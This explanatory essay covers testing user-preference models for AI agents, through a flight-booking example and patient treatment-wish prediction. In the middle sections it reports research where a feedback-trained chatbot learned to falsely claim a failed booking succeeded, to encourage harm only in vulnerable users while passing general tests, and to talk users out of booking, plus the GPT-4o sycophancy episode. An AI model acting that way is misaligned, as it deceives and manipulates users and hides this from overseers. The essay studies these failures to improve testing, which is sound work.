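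These guarantees also hold only on average. Suppose that 40 of the 400 purchases made with Model B were for travellers who pay for themselves, and that both unwanted tickets went to them. Their approval rate is then 95%, and their average loss is 5 per purchase, compared with 1 if the assistant had asked first. Business travellers, who account for the other 360 purchases, are spared 360 notifications and get no unwanted tickets.

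*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a stronger standard, multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many subgroups. A developer could include self-paying travellers, older travellers and people who have just changed jobs. But smaller groups contain fewer cases, and Marta alone may give the assistant only a dozen in a year. Even in a large group, finding two unwanted tickets among 400 isn't enough evidence that the true approval rate is above 99%. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration gives a hospital a guarantee about its patients in general, which the hospital can't extend to each patient.

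### Frost, heat and wind

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much this matters in practice, because forecasters have decades of records and soon learn whether they were right. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, December 2025) compared two leading models on decisions that depend on the weather. The models were the physics-based system of ECMWF, the European weather centre, and ArchesWeatherGen, which uses machine learning. Each produced 50 forecasts for each occasion in 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

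In the first task, a farmer decides whether to protect plants from frost. Protection costs money, but unprotected plants die below a critical temperature. The researchers varied this temperature between −4 °C and 4 °C, and also varied the cost of unnecessary protection relative to that of lost crops. For each forecast, they chose the action with the lowest expected cost, then calculated what it would have cost given the actual weather.

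The two models were about equally good at predicting temperature 15 days ahead by the usual measure of forecast quality, but which one was better for a farmer could depend on the crop. Using the machine-learning model reduced costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive plants.

A similar pattern appeared in decisions about protecting people from heat. The machine-learning model had up to 9% lower costs ten days ahead at high temperature thresholds, but the standard measures did not reveal this difference. It also did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The models differed little in the third task, in which a wind farm operator commits in advance to delivering a certain amount of power. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, which makes it closer to what the general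 measures assess.

The researchers found no real cost functions, so they invented plausible ones. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, so the records may explain part of the difference in costs. A second measure, the gap between expected and actual cost, is harder to interpret because they calculated it separately for each forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of a 50% chance of frost has a gap, since the frost either comes or doesn't.

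Even so, the result is a warning for developers of user models. They have far fewer observations than forecasters, and their users differ at least as much as farmers do in how badly a mistake affects them. A single accuracy figure is unlikely to identify the best model for every user.

### Training a model for the decision

If the decision is known, developers can also train the model for it. In ordinary training, a model learns to make its predictions as close as possible to what happened. In decision-focused learning, it learns to reduce the cost of the actions its predictions lead to. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the usual measure of that cost for one case:

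$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat c) - c^{\top} w^*(c)$$

Here $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $w^*$ the decision that would be best if the costs in brackets were correct. (This $c$ is unrelated to the cost of asking.) The measure is the extra cost of acting on the predicted costs instead of the true ones. For the assistant, it is 100 for buying an unwanted ticket, 1 for asking a question and 0 for making a correct purchase.

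Liu's example is a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number $x$ between 0 and 8. Drivers should switch routes at about $x = 1$. The straight line that best fits the data puts the switch at $x = 4$, because it is also fitted to all the points at high $x$, where the right choice is obvious. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses a cost of 1 at about $x = 1$, so it leads to nearly perfect decisions.

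The example also shows why to collect data near $x = 1$, where they improve the decision, rather than above 4, where they mostly improve the fit. By the same reasoning, a developer of Marta's assistant would learn most from asking travellers about offers with predictions close to 99%. A developer interested only in overall accuracy would probably ask about offers near 50%, where the model is least certain and the assistant will ask the traveller anyway.

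This kind of training is difficult because small changes in a prediction usually leave the action unchanged, so the algorithm often has no signal for which way to adjust the model. Developers use smoother substitutes for the true loss from a decision, but these can introduce errors. The method also discards information. Liu explains that when an ordinary model has the right form for the data, decision-focused training can learn more slowly than ordinary training. Its advantage is greatest when the model is too simple, like the straight line.

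For one person, the largest obstacle is the cost function. The developer would have to train on many travellers' data and would probably use the same $L$ for all of them, although the same loss hurts some people far more than others. Training with $L = 100$ prioritizes accuracy around the 99% threshold. If Marta loses her job and an unwanted ticket becomes ten times as bad for her, the threshold moves to 99.9%, where that model may be no better than an ordinary one. Unwanted purchases, the most harmful mistake, are also rare, so even 1,000 cases may contain only a few.

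### Conformal prediction sets

Another approach is to have the model list every answer it can't rule out. Conformal prediction produces such lists with a guarantee about how often they contain the right answer, and it works with almost any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version. Suppose the developer has 99 past flight changes that played no part in training, and wants lists that are right at least 90% of the time:

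1. For each past case, calculate a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the traveller's actual answer. Surprising answers get high scores.
2. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new offer, list every answer whose score would be 0.75 or less, which means every answer with a predicted probability of at least 25%.

If the new case is like the past ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. KnowNo, a robot system that Derner describes, acts when the list has one option and otherwise requests help.

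For Marta, the list includes "wants the flight", which has a probability of 90%, but not "doesn't want it", which has 10%. Because the list has only one answer, the assistant buys the ticket, at an expected cost of 10 instead of 1. The developer chose the 90% level without considering the cost of a mistake, and nothing in the method corrects this. Derner therefore prefers calibrated probabilities, which a developer can combine with any set of costs.

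A stricter guarantee can still allow too many errors when the assistant acts. Suppose the developer requires lists that are right 99% of the time, and 400 of 1,000 lists contain a single answer. The other 600 contain both possible answers, so they can't be wrong. The assistant acts only in the 400 single-answer cases, and all ten permitted errors could fall there, which would make it wrong 2.5% of the time when it acts. The average loss per purchase would then be 2.5, still more than the loss from asking a question. To keep the error rate among those 400 cases at 1%, the developer would need lists that are right 99.6% of the time overall.

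The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, so it fails if Marta changes jobs or the airline changes its refund policy. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers have wrongly described these lists as giving "personalized" uncertainty. A 90% guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Guarantees for chosen groups are possible but need more data, as multicalibration does.

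Prediction sets suit a cautious agent better. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that an agent which wants the best result it can secure with, for example, 99% probability needs only a suitable list of possible outcomes. It can then choose the action whose worst result on that list is least bad. If "doesn't want it" is on Marta's list, the worst result of buying is an unwanted ticket, so the assistant asks. But this approach ignores how bad the result could be in the remaining 1% of cases. An agent that minimises average loss needs to know how probable each outcome is.

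### When nobody knows the decisions in advance

There is still a good argument for improving general accuracy. A company that builds a user model rarely knows everything agents will do with it. The model that predicts whether Marta wants a flight today may help draft her emails next month and manage her savings next year, and mistakes would have different consequences in each task. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, give this as a reason not to tie a model to one task. They also point out that a perfect prediction ranks first for every task, so only imperfect predictions can rank differently from one task to another. Improving a model in general therefore tends to reduce how much these rankings can differ.

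A miscalibrated predictor can be at least as useful as a perfectly calibrated one for every possible decision. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example in which it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 100% or 0% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the rest, it gives 51% when the true frequency is 49%, or 49% when the true frequency is 51%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, so a developer who rejected every miscalibrated model would reject the better one.

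Errors near certainty are more harmful to high-stakes decisions. A forecaster who gives 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry one separates them perfectly, but an agent that acts only above 99.5% would never act on these forecasts. For that agent, they are no better than a constant 50%. Feng and colleagues write that they can be strictly worse, but both errors are towards the middle, so they can only make the forecasts less helpful. Overconfident forecasts can be worse than a constant one. With Model A, which is overconfident near certainty, the assistant's costs were 800 higher than with a model that gives every traveller 80%.

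Feng and colleagues compare two models by putting all decision tasks on a common scale and calculating the largest advantage each model has over the other in any task. Model A's advantage over Model B is at least 0.04 per case, based on tasks in which only the number of correct predictions counts. Model B's advantage over Model A is at least 0.01, based on the flight purchases, whose costs are divided by 100 to fit the common scale. Model A has the larger number, even though using it to buy flights would waste travellers' money. A provider with thousands of unknown customers has good reason to consider both numbers, but a developer who already knows the agent will buy flights should use the costs of buying flights.

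Gopalan and Hu describe a way to combine the two approaches. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a rich enough collection of groups can do as well as the best of a given class of simpler models under many loss functions at once. This property is called omniprediction. Shahroudi and colleagues propose a more modest compromise. They use a general measure of accuracy that gives extra weight to the outcomes that matter most for the later decision, and they learn the weights from examples of how that decision turned out.

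The two kinds of test can happen at different stages. The provider can improve the user model in general and publish detailed calibration results, especially near 0% and 100%. Before an agent is allowed to act on the model without asking the user, the agent's developer should set $c$ and $L$ for that action, calculate the threshold, and measure how often people approve when the prediction is above it. If the agent will search many flights and buy the one with the highest score, the test has to include that search, because the highest score is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

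## How acting on the prediction changes its accuracy

The airline offered Marta a single flight. Suppose her assistant instead searches 100 flights, predicts how satisfied she would be with each, and books the one with the highest prediction. Even if its predictions are right on average across the 100 flights, the prediction for the one it books will usually be too high, because the assistant is more likely to pick a flight it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased.

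A user model that passed its tests can still fail when developers train an agent to earn high predictions, because the training pushes the agent towards cases the model gets wrong. The agent can also change the person, or the rating that testers compare the prediction with.

### The best of 100 flights

Suppose Marta's true satisfaction with flights follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each prediction adds an independent error with the same distribution. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 10 predictions averages about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. True satisfaction and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the 2.18 is error, and Marta's true satisfaction with that flight averages only 1.09.

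| Flights searched | Prediction for the flight booked | Its true value | True value of the best flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A longer search still gets Marta a better flight, but the assistant also overestimates that flight's value by more. If she wants the assistant to book without asking only when a flight is worth at least 2, the flight it picks from 10 seems good enough but is usually worth much less than that.

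The chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the options differ a lot. With three equally good options and errors of the same size as above, the average shortfall is 0.85. This drops to 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 if they are three units apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures. An assistant that has already removed the obviously bad flights chooses among similar ones, where the shortfall is largest.

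### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about such options, which lowers the high estimates. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and the errors average zero, the corrected estimate for an option with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = m + (s - m)\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $m$ is the average true value, $\sigma_v$ the standard deviation of true values and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. In the flight example the fraction is one half, which turns 2.18 into 1.09 and 3.55 into 1.77. Testers can estimate the fraction by fitting a straight line from predictions to real ratings on held-out people and reading off its slope.

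The original predictions were unbiased, meaning that flights with a true value of 1 had an average prediction of 1. Shrinking makes them calibrated instead, meaning that flights with a prediction of 1 have an average true value of 1. The assistant needs calibrated predictions because it has only the predictions, not the true values, when it chooses a flight.

If the errors are equally large for every flight, shrinking the scores never changes which flight comes first, but it can change whether that flight is good enough to book without asking. If the errors differ in size, shrinking can also change the order. Suppose a flight on Marta's usual airline scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and a flight on an airline she has never used scores 2.6 with an error variance of 1. The corrected scores are 1.6 and 1.3, so the assistant should choose her usual airline.

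The correction requires the developer to know both spreads. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 but the developer believes it is 1, the best of 10 flights has a predicted score of 3.44, which the developer corrects to 1.72, but the flight's true value is only 0.69. A reader of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious what to assume about the true values. For Marta's assistant, the answer depends on whether the average covers the flights that travellers in general take or only those she would consider. The slope may also be wrong at the top of the list, because few test cases have predictions as extreme as the winner's.

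### Training an agent on predicted satisfaction

Searching leaves the agent unchanged, but developers can also train the agent to produce results with high predicted satisfaction. Most chatbots learn in a similar way from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

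Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised too far against a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

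They used two methods. In reinforcement learning, the agent itself changes. In best-of-n sampling, the agent stays the same, but it writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the answers from those the agent originally gave. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were without optimisation.

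Gao and colleagues note that the optimizer's curse, as in the flight example, can't explain the fall. With bell-shaped errors, a higher score always means a higher true value on average, though the true value rises by less than the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Marta's assistant could make the same mistake with connections. Travellers with 35 minutes to change planes are less satisfied than those with 90, so a user model may learn that more time is better, and an agent trained on it may book her a nine-hour wait.

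More preference data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for how far data can take an agent. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence (the square of $d$). When $K$ exceeds log $M$, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks making the agent worse. Picking the best of 100 answers instead of the best of 10 raises $K$ from about 1.4 to 3.6, so by this rule the reward model needs about nine times as many comparisons to keep up.

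Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √log $M$ increases by a factor of only 1.4. The rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak scores, and log $M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, whereas a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A gold model again replaced people. Human raters are inconsistent and can be fooled, so the limits for real satisfaction may be tighter.

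### Whether accuracy predicts the trained agent

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of already ranked answers. Whether this works depends on how they use the model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers to other questions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.87, so benchmark accuracy was a good guide to how well a model selected answers. But most of those questions were about maths, code or facts, which are easier to judge than one person's satisfaction.

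In reinforcement learning, benchmark scores were a poor predictor of agent quality. Among 17 reward models, those with very low scores produced weaker agents, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced agents of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring models barely improved the agent because they had been built from a different base model. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

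*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. The model might rank every pair of itineraries correctly but give almost the same score to all those the agent is likely to propose, and much lower scores only to absurd ones. The agent then gets almost no indication of how to improve. An inaccurate reward model that separates the likely proposals more widely can raise true quality faster. The same reward model can also work well for one agent and badly for another, because the two agents propose different itineraries. Accuracy on a fixed set of itineraries is therefore a poor guide to how well training will work, and testers should measure accuracy on the agent's own proposals.

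There is less evidence about personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with two good answers, only one of which met the particular user's criteria. Without any information about the user, the most accurate reward model picked that answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Adding the user's history to the prompt generally made the models less accurate.

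The researchers then used six of the reward models to train small agents. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the trained agents, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer an agent. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so 0.37 is compatible with no relationship. Testing each model on thousands of questions measures its accuracy precisely but doesn't increase the number of models being compared.

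Checking a reward model's reasons may help. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices in writing. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy correlated with the quality of the agents trained on them at only 0.366, while a score that also took the explanations into account correlated at 0.947. The first correlation is weak partly because the models had similar accuracy, between 73% and 76%. Still, the large difference suggests that when a reward model makes correct choices for bad reasons, the agent learns those reasons in training. The same could happen with a user model that relies on her employer's travel policy to predict that Marta will choose direct flights.

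### A satisfaction score that nobody has trained on

In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) present TRACE, a model that predicts user satisfaction from the course of a conversation without using its content directly. Its predictions could serve as a reward for training. Software turns each message into a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together. TRACE uses the distances between points and the timing of messages to check, for example, whether the assistant repeats itself or drifts away from the user's goal.

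The data came from about 2,100 conversations that users rated from 1 to 5. Testers left out each of 76 users in turn and checked, over 5,423 pairs of conversations, how often the model gave the higher score to the one the user had rated higher.

| Predictor | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| TRACE | 68.20% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.04% |
| Both combined | 80.17% |

This is good evidence that timing and structure improve predictions beyond what the text alone provides, and it applies to new users because the data were split by person. Gooding and Grefenstette propose training agents to maximize TRACE, but they did not train one this way. All the conversations came from an assistant that had not been trained to raise its TRACE score.

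An agent trained on the TRACE score might find ways to raise it that don't help users. Users were less satisfied when the assistant's answers resembled each other. In one example, the assistant apologises twice in nearly the same words, and an agent could raise its score by rewording the second apology without solving the problem. Long conversations also had lower ratings, so an agent might learn to end them early. Satisfaction was highest when a poor first answer led into a stable conversation, which could teach an agent to start badly on purpose. No experiment shows that an agent would learn any of this. To find out, researchers would have to train one on TRACE and ask new users to rate it.

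### Earning the rating by other means

An even simpler option for an agent trained on people's own ratings is to change the rating without improving the result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest version and trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

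In one scenario, the user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it had not tried to book. If Marta's assistant falsely told her that the booking had succeeded, she would give it a thumbs-up at 3:31 and learn at the airport that she had no ticket.

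Average ratings can hide this behaviour completely. In another scenario, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them, giving the others appropriate advice. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would include none of the 2% about 36% of the time. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this chatbot looked no worse than the original.

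The researchers tried to prevent the problem by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice. Mixing in safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often it would arise in practice. The chatbots were also small models from 2024. The booking scenario is the most worrying for an agent with a payment card because any user who can't see the error may reward the lie, not just a vulnerable one.

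### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

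The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The model's offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, where a small number of people try the new version and the company compares it with the old one. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call".

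The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward used. If training teaches a model to earn a thumbs-up by flattery, a test that counts thumbs-ups records the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check because their opinions had not been part of the reward. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for flattery to its launch process.

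### Changing what the person wants

An agent can also raise satisfaction by changing what the person expects, because people judge a result partly against their expectations. If the assistant first warns Marta that a new flight may cost $800, she will probably be happier to pay $400. Her satisfaction is real, and a prediction of it would be accurate, but the warning does not make the flight any better.

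*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents use this kind of influence deliberately, by estimating a person's trust, comfort and expectations and acting to shape them. A robot that detects someone losing trust in it might slow down and make its movements easier to follow. Depending on the situation, an agent might correct unrealistic expectations or try to pleasantly surprise the person by exceeding low ones.

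They argue that agents influence people in any case, and that designers can limit this influence only if the system represents it explicitly. They suggest, for instance, a cap on how fast an agent may change a person's trust. They also concede that an agent able to influence someone for the better can use the same means for the worse. The safeguards are so far only proposals. In their one small study, people who watched a remote-controlled robot could usually tell whether its driver was trying to look competent. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects opinions of it, but not that anyone can keep such influence within limits.

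Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it come true. Suppose the user model overestimates how much Marta dislikes changing planes, and the assistant books only direct flights for a year. She gets used to them and starts to find connections unbearable. The model's predictions now match her answers, so it appears more accurate when tested. To tell whether the model predicted her preferences correctly or the bookings changed them, testers need a comparison group of similar travellers who kept choosing their own flights.

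### Testing what the agent actually does

Testers of an agent that searches should collect ratings of both the options it selects and random ones. Suppose 400 travellers each rate one flight that the assistant chose and one drawn at random from its search results. On the random flights, the average prediction and the average rating are both 3.2 out of 5. On the chosen flights, the average prediction is 4.6 and the average rating is 3.9. The user model is right on average for random flights, but it overestimates ratings of the flights the assistant would book by 0.7 points. With 400 ratings and a standard deviation of 1 point, chance would move the average by only about 0.1. The test has to use the same number of search results as the real agent, because the gap grows with the number of results.

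Old ratings are not enough to check an agent trained on predicted satisfaction, because people gave them for an earlier agent's behaviour. Developers can save several versions during training and have new people rate each one. If the predicted score rises from one version to the next while people's ratings fall, training has gone too far. The version with the best ratings will probably look somewhat better than it is, because picking it is another case of the optimizer's curse. A further group of people should therefore rate it before release, and none of these ratings should be used in training.

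Because an agent can influence people's ratings, testers should also measure outcomes that it can't easily change. The airline's records show whether a booking exists, whatever the assistant told Marta. But an assistant that talks people out of travelling would pass this check, because there would be no false bookings to find. Testers should also count how many people who asked for a ticket ended up without one, and compare that number with the number for an agent that wasn't trained on ratings. Ratings given after people have checked the result help too, though an agent could still raise them by lowering people's expectations.

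Testers also have to look beyond averages. They can recruit people who are more likely to trust the agent too much, and read the conversations with the best ratings as well as the worst. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because a chatbot that has learned to target particular users may behave perfectly in a general test.

### What repeated feedback can correct

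Arguably, developers don't need to get everything right in advance, because they can keep collecting feedback, retrain the user model on the agent's latest behaviour, and correct drift as it appears. If the assistant starts booking nine-hour waits, travellers will complain, and the next version of the model will learn that longer waits are not always better.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much this could help with overoptimisation. If developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

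$$\beta\, d \log k$$

so more rounds keep helping, but each adds less than the one before. This assumes that every round behaves like the first and that the distances $d$ simply add up, which the researchers did not test. By their analysis, fresh feedback also leaves the part of the loss that comes from ordinary selection among noisy scores as it was.

Feedback can correct a prediction only if the feedback is right. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot received new ratings of its latest version in every round, but its behaviour got worse because the simulated users rewarded its lies. More rounds would have taught it to lie more reliably. Developers need to add information the users lacked, such as an error message from the chatbot's booking tool.

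The GPT-4o update both supports this reply and shows its limit. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could still restore the previous version. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update. Restoring the old model did not undo any impulsive decisions the new one had encouraged.

Useful feedback may also come too late when an agent spends money. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 bookings a week, on average four weeks before the trip, and its developer waits for ratings two weeks after the trip. By the time the typical first-week booking has a rating, the assistant has made about 60,000 more. If 1% of those are unwanted, non-refundable tickets at $400, travellers have lost $240,000, and retraining the model won't recover the money. Staged monitoring can reduce the number of people exposed to such an error. The assistant can also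 book refundable fares where they exist, so that someone can still cancel the flight when a traveller complains.

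## When the person cannot be asked: predicting patients' treatment wishes

Unlike a traveller booked on the wrong flight, an unconscious patient cannot complain when a prediction of his wishes is wrong. Suppose Marta's father, Tomas, is 78 and unconscious after a severe stroke. A machine is breathing for him, and his doctors need to know whether to try to restart his heart if it stops. He might recover enough to talk with his family, or he might never wake up. Whether that chance justifies the treatment depends on what Tomas would think of each outcome, and he left no instructions.

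*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when an important decision was due. An advance directive, a document stating which treatments someone would want if they became unable to decide, can help. But most people have never written one, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision.

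A surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient chose earlier, then has to decide for the patient. Marta is supposed to make the choice her father would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. So she has to predict his wishes, much as her travel assistant predicts hers, but she can't ask him first and may never learn whether she was right.

### How well relatives predict

Human surrogates are the benchmark for any software that makes this prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. In one scenario, which is close to Tomas's situation, the patient has had a stroke, is in a coma and can't breathe without a machine, and the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely.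 The question is whether the doctor should try to revive the patient if their heart stops (scenario quoted in full in Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007).

Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. According to Shalowitz and colleagues, several studies found doctors even less accurate.

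One possible reason is that surrogates rely partly on their own wishes. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024), 1,445 Americans read about unconscious 85-year-olds and said whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. For patients with dementia whose wishes were unknown, 11% of respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves chose life-extending treatment, compared with 51% of those who would want such treatment even if it left them dependent on others. For patients without dementia, the figures were just under half and 92%.

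The same lead researcher repeated the experiment with nearly 6,000 people. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were again more likely to recommend it for a patient. They also recommended it less often when the patient had dementia (21.5% versus 39.8%).

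Both studies asked people to advise on a stranger's treatment. Marta knows her father, so she can draw on more than her own values. The results therefore show that surrogates' values can influence the choice, but not how many of the wrong predictions in the 2006 review were due to that influence.

### Predicting from other people's wishes

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a rule based on the general public's wishes could predict a patient's wishes as well as relatives do. They used American surveys to write a simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. For Tomas, the rule predicts that he wants treatment unless his doctors think he has almost no chance of talking with his family again.

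The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% on the same scenarios. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so surrogates' knowledge of the patient gave them no measurable advantage over a guess about people in general.

The researchers left out scenarios with health states that the surveys did not cover, which gave the rule one advantage in the comparison. They also believe the remaining scenarios were easier than average, because surrogates scored ten points higher on them than in the whole review.

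In 2014 Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, health, values and treatment wishes, then use the patterns to estimate the probability that a particular patient would want a treatment. Funer and Hempeler describe three possible roles for the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, determine the decision unless the surrogate objects, or determine it unless there is a compelling reason to think the estimate contradicts the patient's values.

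Critics objected that Tomas's treatment should not depend on what other 78-year-old men want. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a personalised version called the P4, a digital twin for treatment decisions. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, then ask it what the patient would choose.

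### The first machine-learning test

Starke and colleagues have already tested a simpler kind of model against real people's answers in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Their models used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.

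The researchers trained three models: one on demographic data alone, one on data that hospitals are likely to have in electronic records, and one that added information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 1,469 people in the Swiss part of the same survey, of whom 65.2% wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everybody would therefore be right about 65% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the best model. The two samples are not identical, so the baseline for the models may differ by a few points, but the best model seems to correct only about one in six of the errors that come from always predicting "yes".

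| Who or what predicted | What they predicted | Correct | Comparison on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 151 scenarios | 68% | – |
| Surrogates | The easier scenarios | 78.4% | 78.5%, rule based on public opinion |
| Machine-learning model | Swiss answers about CPR | 70.6% | About 65%, always "yes" |

The 2.6-point gap between the first and third rows doesn't show that the model beats surrogates, because the surrogates predicted different people's answers to different questions, many of them about comas or breathing machines. Accuracy depends heavily on how much people disagree about a question. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who always predicted "no" for that question would be right 75% of the time, more often than either the model or the surrogates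 in the table. The comparison with partners is much more informative, because it covers the same people and the same question.

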